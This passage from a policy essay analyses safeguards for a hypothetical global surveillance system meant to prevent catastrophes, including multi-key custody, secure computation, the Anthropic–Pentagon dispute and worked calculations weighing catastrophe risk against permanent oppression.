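| Input verification | The data come from a trusted source | Each company signs its records, so an outsider cannot insert false orders |
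| Output verification | Outsiders can check the processing | An auditor confirms that the approved search ran, without reading the orders |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use alone | Adding a genome to the list takes the consent of several bodies |

Simple arithmetic shows how input privacy can work. Suppose three companies want to know how many suspicious orders they have received in total, without revealing their own figures. The first has 3, and splits it into three random numbers that add up to 3, such as 10, −9 and 2. The second splits its 0 into −4, 6 and −2, and the third splits its 4 into 1, 5 and −2. Each company sends a different one of its numbers to each of three computers, and each computer adds up the numbers it receives. The computers' totals are 7, 2 and −2, which add up to 7, the total number of suspicious orders, though no computer has seen any company's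 figure. Secure multi-party computation extends this idea to far more complicated searches, but requires many more messages between the computers. If the operators of all three computers conspire, they can combine the pieces and read all the private data.

When Trask and colleagues wrote, the technology was still some way from a worldwide system, and they noted a lack of general-purpose software. *Syft 0.5* (2021) demonstrated a general-purpose tool, but with only two parties, and part of the checking still relied on the credibility of an outside authority.

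Encryption also doesn't make a detector more accurate, so one that wrongly flags 8 million people will still do so when it works on encrypted data. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics, can strictly limit what anyone learns about a particular person. This is useful for counting infections in a city, but not for a search meant to identify someone.

### Four keys out of five

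Flow governance matters most for preventing abuse by officials, because it determines who can change what the system looks for. One method is to divide control, as banks do with deposit boxes that need more than one key. For example, the system could require four of five keyholders to agree before anyone can open a person's recordings. The keyholders might be a court, the police, a privacy regulator, a parliamentary committee led by the opposition, and a foreign government.

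If each keyholder independently has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least four of the five are corrupt is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.7 per cent. But honest keyholders can be ill, asleep or out of contact. If each is unavailable one time in ten, at least four are available about 92 per cent of the time, so the rule blocks about 8 per cent of genuine emergency requests.

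| Keys required, out of five | Chance that enough keyholders are corrupt | Chance of blocking a genuine emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 2 | 26 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 3 | 6 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 4 | 0.7 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 5 | 0.03 per cent | 41 per cent |

Adding keyholders can reduce both risks. If the system required five of seven keys, the chance of misuse would be about 0.5 per cent and the chance of blocking its use in an emergency would be under 3 per cent. The difficulty is finding seven bodies that no single government can pressure.

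The protection from requiring several keys depends largely on the keyholders being independent. If one government controls all five keyholders and has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance of misuse is 20 per cent however many keys the rule requires. Even a 10 per cent chance that one government controlled all the keyholders would raise the overall risk under the four-key rule from 0.7 to 2.6 per cent. The risk also builds up over time. A 0.7 per cent chance of misuse every year would amount to a chance of about 29 per cent over 50 years.

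A system that has only hours to stop an attack might need a faster way to open the recordings. For example, any two keyholders could open them for 48 hours. Access would then end unless four agreed to extend it. But 48 hours is plenty of time to copy a list of the government's opponents. Once somebody has a copy of the data, technical limits no longer control what they do with it, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem.

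### Provable benefits and monitors that forget

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He doesn't think anyone could prove mathematically that the whole system is beneficial, because that is a claim about the real world. For instance, engineers might prove that a program reveals only the agreed answer, but they can't prove that the police will obey a judge.

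Nielsen is hopeful partly because existing surveillance is so badly designed. Most of it has little outside oversight, seldom divides the work among people with different motives, and often faces no effective competition, so there are obvious improvements to try. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. Courts, journalists and rival companies may account for much of that restraint, and a powerful containment institution could weaken them. Nielsen also says surveillance tends naturally towards monopoly, which makes competition hard to arrange, though several rival auditors could check a single collector. He presents abuse-resistant surveillance as a research question and has not designed a system. He suspects there are other ways out of a vulnerable world.

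Another proposal is to have AI monitors examine the raw recordings on sealed hardware. A monitor could send out only a fixed message, such as "no threat" or "investigate", and the hardware would then erase everything the monitor had seen. A human guard who learned of a neighbour's affair might gossip about it or blackmail the neighbour, but the monitor would keep no record of it.

Limiting the monitor's answers protects people much less if somebody changes the question. One yes-or-no answer about each of 8 billion people fits into a one-gigabyte file. If the question changed from "Is this person building a bomb?" to "Does this person oppose the government?", the same system would produce a complete list of opponents instead of a list of suspects, even if it had erased every recording.

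Forgetting also weakens security. A monitor that starts afresh each day may miss a plot that takes three months, and investigators would have no recordings to search after an attack. It would also be hard to find out why the monitor had flagged an innocent person. The operators could keep an encrypted copy that only the keyholders could open, but that would recreate an archive that could be stolen.

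### Watching the watchers

Under Brin's reciprocal transparency, citizens and police can watch each other. One advantage over encryption, which hides data, is that an ordinary person can understand a film of police misconduct without trusting an expert.

The security writer Bruce Schneier replied in "The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'" (2008) that equal access to information doesn't produce equal power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search for you in databases and put your name on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Schneier argued that opening the government's records reduces the imbalance of power and that exposing citizens to the government increases it.

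Schneier's objection to Brin's exchange is strong, but it supports half of the exchange, making officials more visible, without doing the same to citizens. A containment system would have to keep the warning signs it looks for secret, but it could still publish how many people it had flagged, how many of them turned out to be plotters, and how often each agency had asked for access.

### Dates, judges and auditors

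A legal expiry date did not stop the collection under Section 702. A stronger version would build the expiry into the keys, which would stop working every year unless four of the five keyholders renewed them. But if the danger were permanent, an accidental lapse could let an attacker through, so the keyholders would need to start renewing well before the deadline.

Independent courts can stop abuses only if they hear about them. A court that meets in secret usually depends on the government's account, so designers could appoint a permanent opponent, with access to the system's records, to argue against each request.

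Random audits are better at catching repeated abuse than a single abuse. Suppose officials make 10,000 searches a year and auditors examine 100 of them at random. If 3 per cent of the searches are improper, the auditors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the only improper search is one that a president ordered on his main rival, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Auditors should therefore examine every search that concerns a politician, judge or journalist, and they should not be employed by the agency they are checking.

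Divided custody means keeping the data in several places, as American phone companies have done since Congress ended bulk collection. A thief or official who gets into one database then doesn't gain access to the others. The companies can also object to an improper request, though a law can forbid them to refuse.

### When a supplier refuses

A company that makes part of a surveillance system can also refuse to help. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

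Anthropic's refusal was fairly narrow. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), its chief executive said that the company already supplied models for intelligence analysis and that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

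If both sides were sincere, they were arguing over who would decide. "Lawful" can also cover more than it suggests. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that its analysts had searched commercially available location data from Americans' phones without a warrant. The article also reports that, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, the department suggested using the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its limits.

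On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Defense Department had relied on two laws, and the results conflicted.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found that a company enforcing its contract's limits in good faith was not an adversary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the official record behind the government's actions as "slim".

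In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the department on 25 September under the other law, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). It held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ruling lets the department remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government.

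On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

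The refusal brought a private contract dispute into open court, which is useful. But the department could still turn to other developers. If six suppliers were capable and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, there would be only a 26 per cent chance that all six refused. Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

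The administration argued that elected leaders, not a technology company, should control the military. The objection is serious because voters can't remove a company's directors, and a supplier able to block abuse might also block a legitimate response to an attack. But if software replaces staff who could refuse an order or leak it, a model trained to refuse may preserve some of the protection those staff provided. Under the Washington ruling, such training can be a reason to exclude the supplier.

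### Two break-ins

Safeguards on official requests offer little protection against people who bypass the request process. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. They had planted hidden software that switched on interception features built into the equipment for police use. Vodafone had not bought the software for managing lawful wiretaps, so these features were supposed to be off. The company discovered the intrusion only after the intruders' software interfered with customers' text messages.

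In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers had broken into several of the country's largest phone companies. The officials linked the group, known as Salt Typhoon, to the Chinese government, which denied involvement. The hackers took many people's call records and reportedly reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. Access to wiretap systems can show a foreign government which of its spies the United States has discovered.

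A four-key rule that existed only in the official procedure would not have stopped either group, because the intruders bypassed the procedure. Making the data unreadable without the keys, as in secure multi-party computation, would have helped more. Even then, a wiretap has to produce a readable conversation for somebody, and an intruder can intercept it at that point. Deleting old data would have limited what Salt Typhoon could take but would not have protected live calls in Greece.

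The Greek case is a particular problem for Bostrom's idea of a system on standby. The interception features were dangerous even though the phone company was not using them, and nobody was monitoring them because they were supposed to be inactive. A standby system would therefore need constant security checks. A worldwide system would also be a far more attractive target than a phone company, and every intelligence service would have a reason to try to break into it.

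### Replacing the safeguards

A ruler who controls the system can get around its encryption by appointing new keyholders, ordering engineers to install different software, or connecting the same cameras to another computer. Keyholders can protect old recordings by destroying their keys in time, but the government can still make new recordings without encryption.

Keyholders in other countries would make a quiet takeover harder. A ruler could not order them to agree, and if he seized the cameras on his own territory, they could warn the world. This safeguard depends on foreign governments that are strong enough and willing to object. If a single world authority ran the system, its critics would have no base outside its control.

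Trask and colleagues recognise that their tools can serve bad purposes. They call the tools "morally agnostic" and say that anyone who promises an ideal flow of information must answer "ideal for whom?" A dictatorship could use the tools to search for dissidents while perfectly protecting the privacy of its supporters.

The strongest limits on abuse are physical. A radiation detector at a port can help find plutonium, but no change of law or software will make it record a conversation. With new software, a camera in a home can be used to look for forbidden books as easily as for bombs. Systems that watch for scarce materials are therefore much easier to protect from abuse than systems that watch people, but easy nukes would require watching people.

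Designers can make a general surveillance system slow to repurpose. If its instructions were fixed in the chips of 8 billion neck-worn tags, a new ruler would have to replace the tags to change them. At 10 million a day, that would take more than two years, and everyone would see it happening. But the operators would face the same delay if hackers found a flaw in the chips, or if somebody invented a weapon that the tags could not recognise.

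## How should the risk of catastrophe be weighed against the risk of lock-in?

A surveillance system that could prevent a catastrophe might also help someone impose permanent oppression. A simple calculation shows how large the risk of lock-in can be before it outweighs the protection, though most of the inputs are judgements.

### The break-even point

The comparison needs four quantities:

- p is the chance of catastrophe without the system.
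- e is the share of that chance the system would remove.
- q is the amount by which the system would raise the chance of oppressive lock-in.
- L is how bad lock-in would be compared with the catastrophe. If L is 10, lock-in is ten times as bad.

Both chances must cover the same period, such as the next hundred years. Leaving running costs aside, the system is worth building only if p × e is greater than q × L.

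Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the system would cut it to 5 per cent. If lock-in and the catastrophe are equally bad, the system is worth building as long as it raises the chance of lock-in by less than 5 percentage points, which is the break-even value of q.

| Case | p | e | L | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 50% | 1 | 5 points |
| Narrower measures already remove 60 per cent of the danger | 4% | 50% | 1 | 2 points |
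| Lock-in is ten times as bad as the catastrophe | 10% | 50% | 10 | 0.5 points |
| Both changes together | 4% | 50% | 10 | 0.2 points |

Narrower measures lower the break-even point because the general system's benefit is then limited to reducing the danger that remains. The plots that escape these measures would probably also be the hardest to detect. If e fell from 50 to 25 per cent as a result, the 2 points in the second row would fall to 1.

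For biological dangers, a figure of 60 per cent is plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25 per cent if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus. With stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, a reduction of 68 per cent. But Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths is 12,000 times as high, and measures that stop amateurs may be much less effective against the few people able to cause a disaster on that scale.

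### Recovering from catastrophe

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is lower than extinction, which makes L especially important. If 15 per cent of humanity died, the remaining people, about 6.8 billion, might rebuild within a few generations, whereas a permanent world dictatorship would by definition allow no recovery.

Bostrom suggests that even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. This is plausible if they would be giving up privacy or national independence, but less plausible if they would also be accepting a substantial risk of permanent tyranny. He also mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis that covers only extinction and other permanent losses. That version would bring L closer to 1, but it would also lower p, because fewer disasters would qualify.

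Catastrophes above his threshold would vary in severity. Suppose one in ten would cause extinction, which is as bad as lock-in, and the rest would be a tenth as bad. The average catastrophe would then be 0.19 times as bad as lock-in, so L would be about 5.3. In the starting example, the break-even value of q would fall from 5 points to just under 1.

L can also be less than 1. Many people under a lasting dictatorship might still have lives worth living, so someone could reasonably think extinction is five times as bad. If the catastrophe were extinction, L would then be 0.2 and the break-even q would rise to 25 points. But oppression can be terrible without being permanent. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, as 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* notes. A world government that killed the same share of people would itself pass Bostrom's threshold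 for devastation.

### When building a system could make lock-in less likely

The quantity q is the risk of lock-in with the system minus the risk without it, so it can be negative. Bostrom's pre-emption argument suggests how this could happen, since a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a crisis.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that frightened governments will hurriedly build a harsh system, and a 20 per cent chance that such a system would become permanent. The risk of lock-in is then 6 per cent even if nobody builds anything now. If a careful early system carried a 3 per cent risk of lock-in and fully replaced the harsh one, q would be −3 points, so the early system would be worth building even if it never stopped an attack.

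If a government in a crisis took over the early system and removed its safeguards, the two risks would add up to about 9 per cent, and q would be +3 points. With these numbers, pre-emption makes q negative only if the early system removes more than half of the later system's danger, and nobody has good evidence on whether it would.

### Relaxing the best case

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with assumptions that favor supporters of surveillance in almost every respect: good people run the system, it is extremely effective, citizens have agreed to it democratically, and it covers the whole world.

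Brewer still sees serious costs. People often need privacy to develop new ideas, and constant observation may push them towards conventional opinions and behaviour. Trusting someone may mean less if cameras make everyone trustworthy by default. Governments might also neglect other defences, leaving the world dependent on surveillance alone.

Some of these harms, unlike lock-in, would be nearly certain, so even small ones matter. If together they were a hundredth as bad as the catastrophe, they would reduce the benefit in the starting example from 5 points to 4, and the break-even q would also fall to 4 points.

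Brewer then drops the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption dropped | What could go wrong | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Good people run the system | Rulers use it against opponents, or attackers get jobs inside it | q rises and e may fall |
| It is extremely effective | It misses plotters, while a false sense of security weakens other defences | e falls |
| Citizens have agreed to it | Governments impose it, and people are less willing to comply | q rises and e may fall |
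| It covers the whole world | Attackers move to a country outside the system or attack from a distance | e falls |

Global coverage matters more than the share of people it adds would suggest. If a small country stayed out and half of all attackers could move there, e would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the break-even q would halve.

Brewer doubts that citizens would agree to global surveillance, since each person would bear a large burden every day for protection against something unlikely to happen to them. Bostrom expects strong support after a few cities have been destroyed. Both could be right, in which case consent would be easiest to get when people were too frightened to examine the safeguards.

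The assumptions also conflict with one another. Making the system global might require forcing it on unwilling countries, which would make it less democratic. If each of the four assumptions had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 per cent.

Brewer concludes that the costs probably outweigh the benefits, but expresses little confidence in the details. One reader replied that worries about anxiety and conformity look small beside a global catastrophe. Brewer agreed that totalitarianism was the main problem, and suggested that harm does not grow in proportion to the amount of surveillance, because some dangers appear only when surveillance covers nearly everyone. If so, narrower measures could provide much of the protection while adding very little to q.

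### The cost of slowing science

A containment institution might also delay useful research. Clancy estimates the harm from such a delay by comparing a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year. The danger in this model is a "time of perils", when advances in biology let many more people engineer deadly viruses. Pausing science delays that time by a year, but also delays gains in income and health.

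A simplified version imagines a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of the time of perils. A one-year pause spares the child that risk, and because the grandchild will never be born if the child dies, it saves 2d lifetimes on average. But the grandchild loses the benefits of a year of science, which Clancy estimates would increase lifetime wellbeing by about 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.261 per cent through longer life. The pause's benefits and harms are equal when 2d is about 0.386 per cent, so d is about 0.2 per cent.

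In Clancy's fuller models, which allow for population growth and for the years it takes a discovery to become useful, the break-even risk is about 0.13 to 0.15 per cent a year. At today's population, 0.13 per cent is roughly 10 million deaths a year, about the number of excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2021.

Clancy estimates the actual danger using a tournament in which superforecasters and biosecurity experts debated their predictions. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of about 0.002 per cent a year, and the experts' about 0.04 per cent. Both are well below the break-even level, so on this measure alone the pause would do more harm than good.

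The possibility of extinction can reverse the result. The experts' answers imply an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 4,400, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 625,000. On the experts' figure, a pause is worthwhile if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figure, it would have to be worth more than about 20,000 to 100,000 such years.

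Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, partly because the people who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, killing a tenth of humanity. Those risks have little to do with each other, so the pattern suggests that these people are pessimistic in general, but it does not show who is right about engineered viruses.

Stopping research also achieves nothing if the dangerous knowledge is already public, and could backfire if faster science would bring defences sooner. Clancy does not model surveillance or lock-in, but the results suggest that an institution that slowed all science by 10 per cent would have to save, very roughly, 10 million lives a decade to make up for the year of progress lost in that time. Bostrom would reply that reliable containment could make it safe to continue research that governments might otherwise have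 to stop.

### Which inputs can anyone measure?

Researchers can study parts of p. In Clancy's tournament data, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster a 4 per cent chance, that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. The experts' figure matches the starting example, but it includes disasters about a fifteenth as deadly as Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity.

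Another method starts with what people can do in a laboratory. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that lets an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and also helps them plan attacks. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which would mean about 12,000 more deaths a year on average. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is a terrible disaster but far smaller than the one a black ball would cause.

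New evidence can lower or raise these estimates. Parry and colleagues report that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of the laboratory trial with novices, and that their forecasts moved closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert said the annual risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

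The effect of narrower measures is easier to test. For example, researchers can order disguised fragments of dangerous DNA and count how many suppliers notice. Mock plots can give only a rough idea of e.

There is very little evidence about q because no world government has ever existed. According to Althaus, who researches related risks, Stephen Clare put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thinks the chance of such a regime controlling a substantial part of humanity's future is considerably higher. Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government lasting at least a thousand years. That is 1,500 times Clare's figure, though the two estimates are for slightly different outcomes.

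These are estimates of the total risk, while q is only the risk a containment system would add. If Clare were right and the system made lock-in 100 times as likely, q would be about 0.33 percentage points, below the break-even value of 0.5 in the example where lock-in is ten times as bad as the catastrophe. If the system added a tenth of Caplan's 5 per cent, q would be 0.5 points and the system would only just break even.

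Clare's estimate is low partly because other countries have a strong interest in resisting a totalitarian superpower. A global containment system could weaken that resistance. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024) lists the takeover of an international governing body as one route to permanent tyranny, and recommends research on the downsides of global coordination. His estimate therefore should not be used for a world that had already built such a body.

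No experiment can measure L. Historians can say how much people suffered under past dictatorships, but comparing permanent oppression with a billion deaths is a moral judgement. If q could be anything from 0.1 to 10 points and L anything from 0.5 to 10, their product could be anywhere from 0.05 to 100 points. The benefit in the starting example is 5 points, so uncertainty about q and L can be enough to leave open whether that benefit outweighs the risk of lock-in.

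### The value of waiting

Waiting is attractive because a government can still build a surveillance system later but may be unable to remove one it has already built. In the meantime, researchers might find a defence or learn that the danger is smaller than people feared.

Waiting too long could leave no time to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and political institutions would not speed up to match. A system that took ten years to build would then arrive after a century's worth of discoveries. The paper also argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, work only if people start on them beforehand. Hurried decisions can also be worse. The paper quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who thought that American leaders would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile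 crisis if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

Governments have options between building and running a surveillance system now and doing nothing. They could build a system and leave it on standby. Or they could build nothing yet but agree on what would trigger construction, what powers the system would have and when those powers would expire.

The next table compares these options using invented numbers. There is a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous invention that would cause a catastrophe, and a system running in time would prevent half of such catastrophes. In 10 per cent of futures without the danger, a false alarm leads governments to activate or build the system anyway. A system that runs constantly adds 4 percentage points to the risk of lock-in. One on standby adds 2, plus another 2 if it is activated. A system built only when the alarm is raised adds 4 if it follows rules agreed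 in advance, and 20 if it is built in a panic.

| Option | Chance of running in time | Catastrophe prevented | Lock-in added | Balance if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run it now | 100% | 5 points | 4 points | +1 |
| Build it now and keep it on standby | 80% | 4 points | 2.3 points | +1.7 |
| Agree on triggers and expiry dates, and build later | 40% | 2 points | 0.5 points | +1.5 |
| Wait and improvise | 10% | 0.5 points | 2 points | −1.5 |

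On these numbers, running the system now is best if L is below about 0.6, and standby is best between 0.6 and 1.1. An agreement in advance is best from there up to about 3.8, and above that it is best never to build the system. However, a government may not be able to guarantee that its successors will never build one. If the realistic alternative is a system improvised in a panic, an agreement in advance can be worthwhile at any value of L, because it adds less lock-in and prevents more catastrophes.

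Agreements made in advance also have weaknesses. A panel of scientists might have to confirm the danger without revealing how to make the weapon, and governments that distrusted the panel might refuse to act. Even if every rule were settled, manufacturing billions of devices could take years, so the 40 per cent chance of being ready may be optimistic.

Expiry dates help most when the danger is temporary. For instance, emergency monitoring could end once enough people had received a vaccine. The emergency law would have to require officials to shut down the equipment and delete the data, since collection under Section 702 continued after that statute expired. If the danger were permanent, governments would have to keep renewing the system, and an expiry date would do less to prevent lock-in.

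### Where the main positions differ

Few writers give numbers for all four inputs. None of the writers discussed below gives one for L, but their positions imply rough values for the other three.

| Position | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Effect of surveillance (e) | Added risk of lock-in (q) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Uncertain, but nobody should be confident that it is low | High for many dangers, with strong global governance | Real, but possibly negative | A reason in favour, without an overall verdict |
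| Nielsen | High enough to take seriously | Depends on the design | Perhaps small with very strong safeguards | Research systems that resist abuse |
| Brewer | Lower than a count of people with bad motives suggests | Doubtful, especially without global coverage | Substantial | Probably a bad idea |
| *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* | Real, but rapid progress can reduce it | Low, or even negative | High | Reject a global surveillance state |
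| Caplan | Easy to exaggerate | Not estimated | Potentially large if fear leads to world government | Be wary of unifying the world |

Tabarrok's position in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* depends least on L, because if e is negative, the system fails the comparison even if lock-in is impossible. Brewer's objections depend more on the design, since a system limited to a few laboratories would avoid most of them. Bostrom and Caplan could agree on every fact about surveillance and still disagree about whether to build the system if one of them thought permanent tyranny was ten times as bad as losing 15 per cent of humanity.
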